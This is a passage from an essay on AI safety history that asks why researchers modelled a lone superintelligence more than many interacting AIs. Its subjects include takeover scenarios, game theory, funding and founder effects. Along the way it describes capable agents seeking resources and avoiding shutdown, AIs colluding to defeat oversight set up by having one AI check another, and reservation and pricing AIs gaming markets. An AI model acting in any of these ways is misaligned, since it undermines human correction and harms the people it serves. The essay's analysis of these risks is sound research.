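They also disagreed about what new researchers should work on. Critch expected companies to work on alignment anyway, because they want products that do what they are told. He thought more progress on reliability would mostly lead to earlier releases, and he preferred that new researchers study bargaining and cooperation. Christiano thought so few people were working on alignment that each one still made a large difference, and that companies might settle for AIs that only appeared to be doing a good job.

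Worst-case planning can explain why people who expected many AIs spent their time on the behaviour of one. It probably also helped keep the lone takeover a priority after belief in it weakened. But it favours preparing for a lone takeover only if multipolar failures are milder, easier to repair or harder to do anything about in advance. Hanson explicitly assumed that people could repair them, and gave reasons. Anyone who accepts Critch's estimates would use the same reasoning to plan for a world of many AIs.

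Researchers may have chosen their worst case partly for convenience. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* remarked that the worst case is often "radically easier to think about" than realistic ones. A world with one powerful AI is easier to think about than a world with thousands.

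## Why one agent is easier to model, train and test than many

Researchers tend to work on problems their tools can solve, and the tools for describing one powerful agent existed decades before AI safety became a field. These tools all get harder to use once other agents respond to the first one's actions. Single-agent framing could therefore have become standard even among people who expected many AIs, because they could make more progress by studying one.

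### One function for everything an agent wants

The most important of these tools is a theorem from the 1944 book in which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern founded game theory. They added the proof in the 1947 edition. The theorem is about an agent that chooses between lotteries, such as a 25% chance of outcome A and a 75% chance of outcome B.

The agent's preferences must meet four conditions. *Completeness* means that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. *Transitivity* means that if it likes *L* at least as much as *M*, and *M* at least as much as *N*, then it likes *L* at least as much as *N*. *Continuity* means that if *M* ranks between *L* and *N*, some mixture of *L* and *N* is as good as *M*. *Independence* means that mixing each of two lotteries with the same chance of a third doesn't change which of the two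 the agent prefers.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if some function *u* gives each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. In symbols:

*L* ≿ *M* if and only if E[*u*(*L*)] ≥ E[*u*(*M*)]

Here ≿ means "is at least as good as". E[*u*(*L*)] is the sum of the utilities of *L*'s possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

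Suppose an AI runs a farm and prefers a full harvest to half a harvest, and half a harvest to none. A theorist can assign a utility of 1 to a full harvest and 0 to no harvest. If the AI is indifferent between a certain half harvest and a 70% chance of a full one (with nothing otherwise), the half harvest has a utility of 0.7. A 50% chance of half a harvest then has an expected utility of 0.35, and a 40% chance of a full one has an expected utility of 0.4, so the AI chooses the 40% chance. With one number for each outcome, the theorist can predict every choice the AI will make between gambles like these.

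The theorem applies to a person, a program or a machine that nobody has designed yet, so a writer can apply it to a superintelligence without knowing how one would work inside. A writer can also draw conclusions without knowing exactly what *u* is. More money, computers and time would help an agent achieve almost any large goal, so a capable agent will probably try to acquire them and to avoid being switched off.

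The theorem alone doesn't support that conclusion, however. Drexler (2019) pointed out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that an agent that never does anything meets the four conditions. So does an agent that values all outcomes equally, or one that acts only once and so can't be inconsistent. A translation program with superhuman knowledge of the world could meet them too, although its task ends with the last word of the text. To get from the theorem to a machine with plans for the whole planet, a writer has to assume that *u* depends on the state of the planet far into the future.

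### Adding a second agent

Suppose a hunter can catch a hare, worth 3, or a stag, worth 4, and is certain to succeed at either. The hunter should choose the stag, and there is nothing more to work out. But if it takes two people to catch a stag, the choice becomes a game. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, took the story from Rousseau and gave it these payoffs, with the first hunter's listed first:

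| | Second hunter goes for stag | Second hunter goes for hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter goes for stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunter goes for hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both go for the stag, they are in an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. They are also in an equilibrium if both go for hares, because a hunter who switches to the stag alone drops from 3 to 0. Both would be better off hunting the stag, but going for it is worthwhile only if the other hunter is more than 75% likely to join in, because 4 × 0.75 = 3. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and treats the two choices as equally likely, should go for a hare. If the hunt needs ten people, each of the other nine has to be about 97% reliable before the stag is worth trying.

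One agent's decision can also be hard to calculate, but it is clear what would count as the answer. In the stag hunt, the payoffs are simple but don't determine what rational hunters will do, so a theorist has to add an account of how the hunters meet and learn. Skyrms argues that the standard theory of rational choice has little to offer on how a group of hare hunters might come to hunt stag. He therefore worked through several models of how behaviour spreads, and they give quite different results.

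| How the hunters meet and learn | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| They meet at random, and better-paid behaviour spreads | A group that mostly hunts hare never changes |
| The same, with rare random switches | Hare nearly all the time |
| They hunt only with neighbours on a circle, with rare random switches | Hare nearly all the time, and the group gets there faster |
| Everyone hunts with one central figure, who seldom changes strategy | Stag about half the time |
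| They quickly learn whom to hunt with, and occasionally imitate the most successful | Everyone hunts stag |
| They quickly learn whom to hunt with, and respond to what their last partner did | A group of stag hunters and a group of hare hunters that never mix |

Predicting whether a hundred superintelligences would keep the peace requires similar assumptions, with far less evidence. Nobody knows how such AIs would choose partners, or whether they would copy the most successful one.

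A theorist may not know which game the agents are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In Skyrms's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. The game changes if there is always a 60% chance of another round and a player who has been cheated never cooperates again. Two such players expect a total of 7.5 each if they cooperate. Someone who defects against such a player expects only 7, so neither gains by defecting, and the dilemma has become a stag hunt. If the chance of another round falls below 50%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

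Critch and Christiano disagree about whether company boards could agree to slow down, and a modeller could support either of them by changing the assumption about how long the companies expect to keep dealing with one another.

### Training in a world that does not react

Machine learning has a similar divide between one agent and many. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) explains it with two standard models of an agent that acts step by step.

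A *Markov decision process* consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability *P* of each next state after each action, a reward *R*, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. *P* and *R* stay the same whichever policy the agent uses, so it can try one policy after another and keep the one that yields the most reward.

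In a *Markov game*, several agents each have a policy. If one agent changes its policy, the others may change theirs in response. The outcomes of the first agent's actions then have different probabilities, even though the laws of physics are the same. The best policy for each agent therefore depends on the policies of the others.

Trivedi and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary Friday evening in San Francisco. Three competing reservation AIs have learned to get tables for their users by making phantom bookings. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices to match the apparent demand. Hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants, although each AI has done well by its own measure.

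Trivedi and colleagues argue that most AI development treats the world as a decision process when it is really a game. Developers train a model on a fixed body of text, refine it with a fixed measure of reward and test it on fixed questions. One underlying assumption, which the researchers call "singleton framing", is that an AI is a lone optimiser and everyone else is an object for it to predict. Bostrom uses "singleton" differently, since his may contain any number of agents.

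Researchers have a good reason to model one agent instead of many, because each added agent multiplies the possible combinations of choices. If each agent has two options at every step, ten agents have about a thousand combinations, and thirty have about a billion. Researchers usually make the problem manageable by treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment, but this simplification fails when those agents adapt.

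How badly the one-agent model fails by treating the world as fixed depends on how powerful the AI is compared with everyone else. The model works well enough for a very weak system, because nobody bothers to react to it. It may also work for a system with a decisive strategic advantage, because nobody's reaction can stop it. Trivedi and colleagues expect the error to grow with capability, since a more capable AI gives others more reason to adapt. That seems right until the others can no longer do anything effective. A researcher who already expects a lone superintelligence to take over therefore loses little by using the one-agent model. But the model leaves out the rivals who might prevent the takeover, so it can't be used to show that they would fail.

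Trivedi and colleagues also answer the objection that one well-aligned system would be easier to make safe than many poorly understood ones. They reply that the single system will still have to deal with people, institutions and other programs after its release, so its designers have only postponed the problem. Also, if its alignment is slightly wrong, nothing else can catch the mistake. Their reply is persuasive for AI that companies release into ordinary markets, where pricing algorithms have already learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicit agreement. The reply would matter less for a system that nobody could compete with.

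### Treating a group as one agent

A theorist can also keep the one-agent tools by treating a whole group as a single agent. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about when a group's preferences can be combined in this way. Suppose that each member's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the group's preferences meet them too, and that the group prefers one option to another whenever every member does. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a possible constant:

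*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) restates the result for machine learning, with the members as separate objectives that one system has to combine. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the conclusion is approximately true when the assumptions are nearly satisfied.

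The theorem appeals to anyone who wants to build one AI to serve many people. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post, applies it to Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which one machine acts on what humanity would want. The post advises readers to give up any other terms they had hoped to add to the machine's utility function, such as one for equality, arguing that the theorem's assumptions are more trustworthy than their intuitions about fairness. Used this way, the theorem combines the conflicting wishes of billions of people into one function for one machine to maximise.

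But the weighted sum works only if people agree about the facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) derives Harsanyi's formula as a special case in which the people an AI serves share the same beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows that when two people have different beliefs, the weights on their wishes have to shift over time towards whoever predicted the AI's observations better. Suppose the two start with equal weights, and the AI observes something that one of them thought 80% likely and the other 20%. Their weights are now in a ratio of 4 to 1, and a second such observation makes it 16 to 1. Both people can accept this in advance because each expects to be the better forecaster. One fixed utility function may therefore be unable to represent even two people.

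Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the group has consistent preferences, which a collection of independent AIs may not have. A single agent that gave equal weight to both stag hunters' payoffs would always hunt the stag, for a total of 8 instead of 6. The theorem describes how a planner should combine the hunters' interests, but two separate hunters may have no planner and may go on catching hares forever.

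People in AI safety seem to have overlooked this gap fairly often. Drexler wrote that people in informal discussions widely assumed that a system of rational AIs could be modelled as one emergent agent, and that some thought it had to be. He called the case for this "extraordinarily weak" and raised two main objections.

Many agents are harder to model than one partly because there is no canonical way to add up different agents' utilities. Suppose one AI gives outcome X a utility of 1 and outcome Y a utility of 0, while another gives X 0 and Y 0.5. X has the higher total. But multiplying all of the second AI's utilities by ten changes none of its choices, and then Y has the higher total, 5 to 1. Harsanyi proved that suitable weights exist under his assumptions, but not that any particular weights are the right ones.

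Drexler's other objection is that treating several AIs as a single agent rules out, from the start, tactics that depend on dealing with them separately, such as asking one to propose a plan and a competitor to find faults in it. These tactics may be some of the best protections people have.

But the AIs might collude. Drexler thought people could prevent this, since a fixed program that turns one input into one output cannot negotiate. His argument is much less reassuring for AIs that exchange messages and remember what they agreed.

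### Drexler's alternative

Drexler also proposed a picture of superintelligence, called Comprehensive AI Services, that does not begin with an agent. In 2019, companies were already selling AI mainly as services such as translation, image recognition and search. Drexler expected these services to expand until they covered nearly every task, including developing new services.

Drexler's AI services could produce something like Good's intelligence explosion without a machine that rewrites itself. AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as interpreting a client's request, suggesting designs, testing a system and collecting feedback from users. As AI takes over more of these tasks, research speeds up and produces better AI for the same tasks. The improvement is spread across an industry of tools, and each finished product stays the same until developers replace it. Agents would be one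 type of product among others. Drexler thought there would be little reason to build a dangerous self-modifying agent, because the services could already do anything its makers might want from it.

Drexler did not claim that this world would be safe. People could use the services to do harm or to build dangerous agents, and a combination of services could behave like one powerful agent without anyone intending it. Since then, developers have put most of their effort into large general-purpose models, which fits poorly with his emphasis on focused systems, although customers often use the same model for thousands of unrelated tasks.

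In his report, Drexler thought the agent model was more complicated than his own. He thought it neither simplified nor explained how an AI would improve itself or become generally capable, and that it came partly from picturing intelligence as a mind. He borrowed his approach from software engineering, where people make a large system manageable by dividing it into parts with clear jobs. To someone used to working this way, a single agent that does everything would seem harder to manage.

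### One human and one AI

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) classifies AI safety research by the number of humans delegating tasks and the number of AIs they delegate to, always listing the number of humans first.

| | One AI | Several AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **One human** | Single/single: a manager instructs an assistant | Single/multi: a manager instructs a team of AIs |
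| **Several humans** | Multi/single: partners share control of one AI | Multi/multi: rival companies each use their own AIs |

An institution can count as one human if it is united enough for an AI to treat it as a single person.

Critch and Krueger observed that much of the technical research on catastrophic AI risk had been about one human and one AI, and they tentatively suggested that this was because the case is conceptually simpler. They also suggested that if AI did wipe out humanity, one could easily describe the cause as a system that hadn't done what people wanted. And getting an AI to do what even one person wants was still difficult in many areas, so researchers had plenty to do before they reached the harder cases. Critch and Krueger called alignment "the first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI into society safely.

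Critch and Krueger doubted, though, that a world with one human and one powerful AI would last long. Outsiders would want some control over the AI, and its creators might disagree about how to use it once they saw what it could do. The creators could also make money by selling copies, while other research groups would try to build their own. Critch and Krueger called this expectation the "multiplicity thesis".

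If Critch and Krueger are right, progress on the simple case of one AI serving one client can lead to the difficult case of many AIs interacting. Suppose a breakthrough lets developers build an AI that reliably serves one client, and they release several to different clients without having worked out how the AIs will affect one another. As a warning, Critch and Krueger cite the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to competing firms' trading algorithms.

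An optimist could answer that people will manage these interactions without special technical research. Critch and Krueger mention the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that banned chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, which governments signed only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. A pessimist might point to the First World War, when military tactics lagged far behind new weapons. Critch and Krueger do not say which outcome is more likely, but think it wise to prepare for the worse one, since nobody could learn from a mistake that killed everyone.

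Critch and Krueger's list of 29 research directions shows how much easier it is to find topics in the simple case. Twelve are listed under one human and one AI, and only four under many humans and many AIs. These numbers exaggerate the difference, because Critch and Krueger listed each direction under the simplest case to which it applied. They also expected work on the simple case to help with the others. Still, a student looking through the list for a thesis topic would have found three times as many for one human and one AI as for many of each.

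### Building and testing single models

Companies have also given researchers reasons to focus on one model at a time. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that "individual" thinking affects how companies build and measure AI and what they aim for.

Part of the reason is the *scaling laws*, regularities that predict how much a model will improve with more parameters, data and computing power. They give companies a fairly dependable way to make a better model. Singer and Garzino Demo don't dispute that this has worked, but they think it has led developers to respond to almost every problem by enlarging one model, when they could also have combined several.

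Benchmarks, the standardised tests that developers use to compare AI systems, encourage the same habit. Most score each model separately, including a well-known one with questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. A high ranking brings publicity, investment and customers, so companies compete to produce the top-ranked model. They then release it under its own name, and millions of people talk to it individually.

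Many leading models contain several "experts" and send different parts of the work to different ones. Singer and Garzino Demo do not count these experts as a group. Developers train them together to reduce the same overall error, so they tend to have the same blind spots. Asking one model to play devil's advocate against itself has a similar weakness. Their way of counting is sensible if the question is whether AIs will catch one another's mistakes. It is less helpful for telling a unipolar future from a multipolar one, because a single company could own a thousand very different models.

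Singer and Garzino Demo probably read too much into some of their evidence. They treat forecasts of when "the" first artificial general intelligence will arrive as a sign that forecasters expect one decisive actor, but people can ask when the first aeroplane flew without supposing that there was only ever one. The pressures they describe also came too late to explain why attention first turned to single systems, though commercial practice can help to explain why it stayed there. The scaling laws they cite date from 2020 onwards, about two decades after Yudkowsky's first scenarios.

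Developers' safety tests also concentrate on single agents. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, which describes the model's abilities and the tests it has been through. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) found hardly any tests in these cards that involved more than one AI. The only exceptions were Vending Bench Arena, in which AIs run competing vending businesses, and some basic tests in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which promotes research on interactions between AIs and so has an interest in pointing out the shortage, but anyone can check the claim against the published cards.

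Tests with several agents are scarce partly because their results are hard to interpret. In the stag hunt, an AI that always hunts hare scores 3, while one that always hunts stag averages 3.6 if 90% of its partners hunt stag, but only 2 if half of them do. Neither AI is better in general, so their ranking depends on which partners the testers pick, and it may change during the test if the partners can learn. Trivedi and colleagues, who want developers to run more tests of this kind, accept that testers would have to specify how the partners learn, how far they try to anticipate the AI they are playing against, and what sort of equilibrium the score should measure. Testers don't have to specify any of this when they give an AI a fixed list of questions.

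### Easier for whom?

The tools for studying several agents are as old as the tools for studying one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem appears in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which is mainly about games, and they wanted numerical utilities largely to assign payoffs to the players.

Hanson described billions of minds with even more ordinary tools. In his account of the upload economy, a competitive market contains so many workers that none of them can noticeably change the wage. Each copied lawyer can therefore take the wage as given and make a one-agent decision, so Hanson didn't have to work out how each would respond to every other. The economist then finds the wage at which the number of workers willing to do the job equals the number employers want.

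A single dominant agent is fairly easy to model, and so is an enormous crowd of weak ones. A handful of powerful agents is hard to model because each has to anticipate the others, as the stag hunters do. Economists have the same trouble with markets of a few large firms. This difficulty can explain why writers on AI risk neglected a world of four or five rival superintelligences, but not why they preferred one superintelligence to a world of billions of uploads, which Hanson had already analysed in 1994.

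The relative ease of working with one agent explains what researchers studied better than what they believed. Specialists surveyed in 2020 thought several misaligned AIs were a more likely cause of catastrophe than a single superintelligence, yet very few AI safety papers are about multi-agent safety. These findings come from different groups of people, but they are consistent with many researchers expecting several AIs but studying one because they knew how to.

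Convenience may have influenced some people's beliefs as well. Someone who works for years with models in which only one agent adapts could forget that this is an assumption. Drexler complained that people routinely treated groups of AIs as one agent, which suggests that some did forget, although he was describing informal conversations and gave no count.

How much simpler a single agent seemed to study also depended on what a person already knew. Someone trained in decision theory or machine learning would naturally start with one agent and its goals, whereas Hanson started with a labour market and Drexler with a list of engineering tasks. Convenience could have steered the whole field towards one agent only if most of its founders had training that made one agent look simple.

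## Founders, institutions and funding

Bostrom and Yudkowsky founded the two organisations where much of the early work on superintelligence took place, and both had been writing about a single decisive power since around 2000. Bostrom had studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI, and later physics and computational neuroscience, according to Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025). Yudkowsky left school early and taught himself. Both men knew the economist Hanson and the engineer Drexler.

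A *founder effect* is the lasting influence of a group's first few members on what the group believes and studies as it grows. It is a form of *path dependence*, in which early, perhaps accidental steps make later steps in the same direction more likely. If the single-agent picture spread this way, it could have become standard without being better supported than its rivals.

### How far an early majority can go

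An urn holds three red balls and one black one. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The chance of red is 3/4 on the first draw, then rises to 4/5 if that draw is red or falls to 3/5 if it is black. After thousands of draws the proportions hardly change, and the first few draws have the most influence on where they settle. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, after George Pólya.

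With this starting mixture, the probability that red's eventual share is below *x* is *x*³. Red therefore has a 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%, chance of ending in the majority, though neither colour is better than the other. One more black ball at the start would cut that chance to about 69%, but adding it when the urn already held 300 red and 100 black would make almost no difference.

Suppose the red balls are researchers who study a single superintelligence, and each newcomer adopts the outlook of whichever researcher they happen to meet. An early majority will then probably last, but it usually won't become overwhelming. Red starts with a 75% share, and its final share still averages 75% and exceeds 99% only about 3% of the time. To dominate almost completely, the larger group has to attract more than its proportional share of newcomers.

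In the economics of technology, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models this stronger kind of reinforcement. It shows that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can lock an economy into one that isn't necessarily the best. IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the original working paper, reports that Arthur needed six years and 14 rewrites to get the paper into a journal.

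The working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models adopters who choose between two technologies in random order, with half naturally preferring each. The same model works for research topics. Suppose newcomers value their favourite topic at 10 and the other at 6, and each person already working on a topic adds 1 to its value because they can review papers, share tools and supervise students. Newcomers will then choose their favourite unless the other topic is at least five people ahead. Until one topic has that lead, the gap between them rises and falls at random. After that, every newcomer joins the leading topic.

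If the topics start with the same number of people, each is equally likely to win, and the contest ends after an average of 25 newcomers. If one starts three people ahead, it has an 80% chance of winning. After a topic wins, its share approaches 100%, which almost never happens in the urn model.

Arthur's purest example of a convention that won without being better is the direction of clock hands. The clock made for Florence cathedral in 1433 ran anticlockwise, but that convention died out after about 1550. Arthur warned historians against explaining such a victory by the winner's superiority, though this doesn't show that the winner was inferior.

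Research may also avoid lock-in, because a researcher who has a handful of good colleagues may not gain much from a thousand more. Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of popularity stop growing. In the example, if only the first three colleagues add any value, popularity can never outweigh the four points by which newcomers prefer their favourite topic, so both topics survive.

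### Two institutes and a blog

Several of the people in this story met on the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg all belonged to it, and Ough counts Drexler as an Extropian too. Hanson ran the list's 1998 discussion of the singularity. No funding steered anyone's research at the time, and members held several views, with no obvious majority for a single machine.

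In 2000 Yudkowsky started the Singularity Institute with two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute at first aimed to build a friendly superintelligence. In 2001 he started a mailing list called SL4, short for "shock level four", his label for readers who were no longer shocked by even the strangest ideas about the future. Ough describes how Yudkowsky's excitement about AI later turned to terror, but he still expected a single machine to determine the future. Early donors were in effect paying for one person's research programme, so their money supported the single-agent picture whether or not they cared about the number of machines.

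In 2005 the technology entrepreneur James Martin gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, initially for three years. Bostrom had only three salaried researchers. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the first major project was a European Union study of human enhancement from 2006 to 2008, and that researchers sometimes had to work on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". Someone at the institute complained at the time that it had to chase academic grants because it received too few private donations.

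The institute also held a workshop on copying human brains into computers in 2007 and published a technical roadmap for doing so the following year. Hanson's world of billions of uploads relies on this technology. So in its first few years, Bostrom's institute contributed at least as much to the groundwork for the leading multipolar scenario as to research on a lone AI.

AI became a major focus of the institute only when Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI, in Sandberg's words, kept "getting out of hand". That chapter grew into *Superintelligence*. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference explicitly about AI, where an early draft of the book circulated. Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey joined as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Neither Martin's gift nor the European grant had been meant for AI work. Bostrom moved the institute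 towards AI because the subject turned out to be deeper than expected, and most of the money for it came afterwards.

The blog Overcoming Bias connected the two circles. It opened in November 2006 as a group blog of the Future of Humanity Institute, where Hanson was a research associate. Yudkowsky became one of the blog's main contributors. In 2009 his posts became the founding texts of a new forum, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

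Of the events in this history, this split most resembles a founder effect in genetics, in which a few individuals leave a varied population and their descendants carry only the variants those few had. (Arthur also made a comparison with genetics, in a passage quoted in the blog post *The murmur of the snarkmatrix…*.) Readers of Overcoming Bias had met both sides of the argument about a single winner. People who came to LessWrong later and read its core texts from the beginning met mainly Yudkowsky's side. They could still look up Hanson's replies, and many did, but most of his later thinking was on a different website.

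### What the donors paid for

The sums grew quickly after *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014.

| Year | Money | Recipient | Did it pay for work on a single agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A small part of Martin's £70 million | Future of Humanity Institute | Hardly, at first |
| 2006 | $100,000 in matching funds from the investor Peter Thiel | Singularity Institute | Yes |
| 2015 | $10 million from Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute, for research grants | In part |
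| 2016 | $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Mostly, but on machines that serve people |
| 2016 | $500,000 from Open Philanthropy | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Yes |
| 2017 | $30 million from Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | Not specifically |
| 2021 | $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research | Cooperative AI Foundation | No, on many agents |

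Ough calls Musk's donation the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. Musk had publicly praised *Superintelligence*, so he was probably thinking of one powerful machine. But the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, distributed the money through an open competition, awarding about $7 million to 37 teams in 2015. One team, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied how to keep a superintelligence's interests in line with human ones, while others worked on autonomous weapons or the economic effects of AI.

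Open Philanthropy's history suggests that funders did not simply adopt the founders' picture. It grew out of GiveWell, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky publicly declined to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2012. One of his objections was that the institute assumed a powerful AI would be an agent, when people might instead build it as a tool, like a map program that suggests a route without driving the car. Karnofsky later wrote that he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and Open Philanthropy became the field's largest donor.

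Open Philanthropy did give money to Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed, in 2016, but the grant was less than a tenth of the one to the Berkeley centre. In its published explanation, Open Philanthropy expressed strong reservations about the institute's research. It said it made the grant partly because the institute had described the alignment problem early, and a founder effect would lead one to expect such a reward for coming first. But it also said it wanted more variety in AI safety research, which a funder trying to enforce one picture would be unlikely to want.

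The larger grant went to a newcomer, Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre. He was an established computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and his career did not depend on the Extropians. The centre's best-known early model has one person and one robot, which has to work out what the person wants by observing their behaviour. The grant did favour a problem with a single AI, the case Critch and Krueger called single/single, but not the picture of a lone superintelligence.

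Most of the money came too late to have made a single superintelligence the standard picture. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI". The two categories may not match exactly, but if they roughly do, about 60% of the total arrived at least three years after the 2020 survey, by which time belief in a lone superintelligence had already weakened.

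Grant records can't show whether a funder preferred single-agent problems or only the people who were working on them. The rejected applications would help distinguish the two. If funders turned down good proposals about many AIs more often than equally good ones about one, their money pushed the field toward studying a single AI. If hardly anyone proposed to study many AIs, funders only funded the kind of work researchers were already proposing. Funders seldom publish the applications they reject, and nobody seems to have made this comparison.

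### How newcomers learn what to work on

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropy of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, began giving large sums to AI safety. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher then at Princeton, wanted to know how the money would affect the field's small, close-knit community. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors used the fund's grants to take a semester off teaching, and that they treated the money like any other grant and didn't ask what larger project it served. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, but the community kept growing.

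Ahmed published the resulting study with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang in *First Monday*'s special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024). They treated AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They traced the origins of its main ideas, then examined its practices in four areas. The abstract posted by CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre, lists these as online community-building (through forums and career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these practices reinforce one another, and that members who move into companies, universities and government take the ideas with them.

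Career advice, forecasting sites, research forums and prizes could each pass on a preference for single-agent problems. For years, the obvious book for a career adviser to recommend was *Superintelligence*. Users of a forecasting site predict when "the first" general AI will arrive. A researcher who posts a paper on a forum gets comments from people who already share its assumptions, and whoever writes the rules of a prize decides what counts as the problem. A student could go through all four without meeting anyone who disapproved of multi-agent research and still never think of doing any.

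But Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community forms and maintains itself, not why its scenarios feature a particular number of AIs. They also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so their study can't show whether AI safety is more uniform than other young fields. Their work makes a founder effect plausible by showing how ideas could pass from early members to later ones, but it doesn't establish whether the idea of a single superintelligence spread that way.

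The best-documented case of the community herding concerns a different subject. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the public that the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability was "misguided", and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. Transformer, which reports this, also quotes two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, on why their colleagues joined in. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." This is Arthur's reinforcement in miniature, since each newcomer makes the topic more attractive to the next. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, which the article discloses, so the criticism is at least not self-serving.)

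If herding helps explain why there are so many papers on interpretability, it may also help explain why there are so few on multi-agent safety. But Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its interpretability work, which suggests that the field can still change direction.

The forums also have filters. *From Paperclips to Bombs* describes how LessWrong's moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before publishing it, and how users with a good record get stronger votes. To join the more selective Alignment Forum, users must earn the trust of existing members. Rules like these let an early majority influence what later readers see. But they did not keep out alternatives to the lone superintelligence, such as Christiano's scenarios and Critch's stories about runaway companies, which both drew long, respectful discussions.

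Interviews also suggest that newcomers don't simply absorb a doctrine. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 specialists, many of whom held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But McLean found more opposition to such views than expected, and a field more divided than an outsider might think. The sample is too small to give reliable percentages, but the result agrees with the 2020 survey.

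Ahmed's concern extends to people outside the field. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says that philanthropists pay for fellowships that place journalists in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of influential figures in AI come from AI safety. Both could have helped the field's ideas reach the public. Because they came well after 2014, they can better explain why the idea of a single superintelligence stayed popular than how it first became popular.

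### Hanson and Drexler on the inside

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom led, gave posts to Hanson, Drexler and Christiano, the three people who had done most to describe AI risk without a lone superintelligence. Hanson was a research associate there when Overcoming Bias began. Drexler joined the staff and, by Ough's account, stayed until the university closed the institute in April 2024. Christiano also spent a period there. The institute published the longest of their arguments, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which its *Archived Papers* include as a technical report of 2019. A founder effect should be strongest where newcomers never hear the alternatives, and the institute was not such a place.

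Yudkowsky's institute hired people year after year to work on problems he had posed. Hanson and Drexler wrote books and reports and had an audience, but neither seems to have built a comparable organisation to develop a multipolar account of AI risk. In Arthur's terms, they had a technology but few adopters. A graduate student in 2012 who found Hanson more convincing than Yudkowsky would have had trouble finding a job, or even a reading group, where they could pursue that view.

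Christiano is the exception. He had collaborators, his own organisation and, as Transformer reports, close personal ties to the field's largest funder. Within a couple of years, his scenarios with several AIs were about as well regarded among specialists as the lone superintelligence. His case suggests that the funders had no fixed objection to a picture with several AIs if someone they trusted proposed it, which fits the idea that they were backing people rather than a particular picture.

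In 2021 the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss charity, funded work on the alternative picture of many AI systems. It committed $15 million to the new Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. That is about 4.5% of Open Philanthropy's total funding for AI safety research, as reported by AlgorithmWatch.

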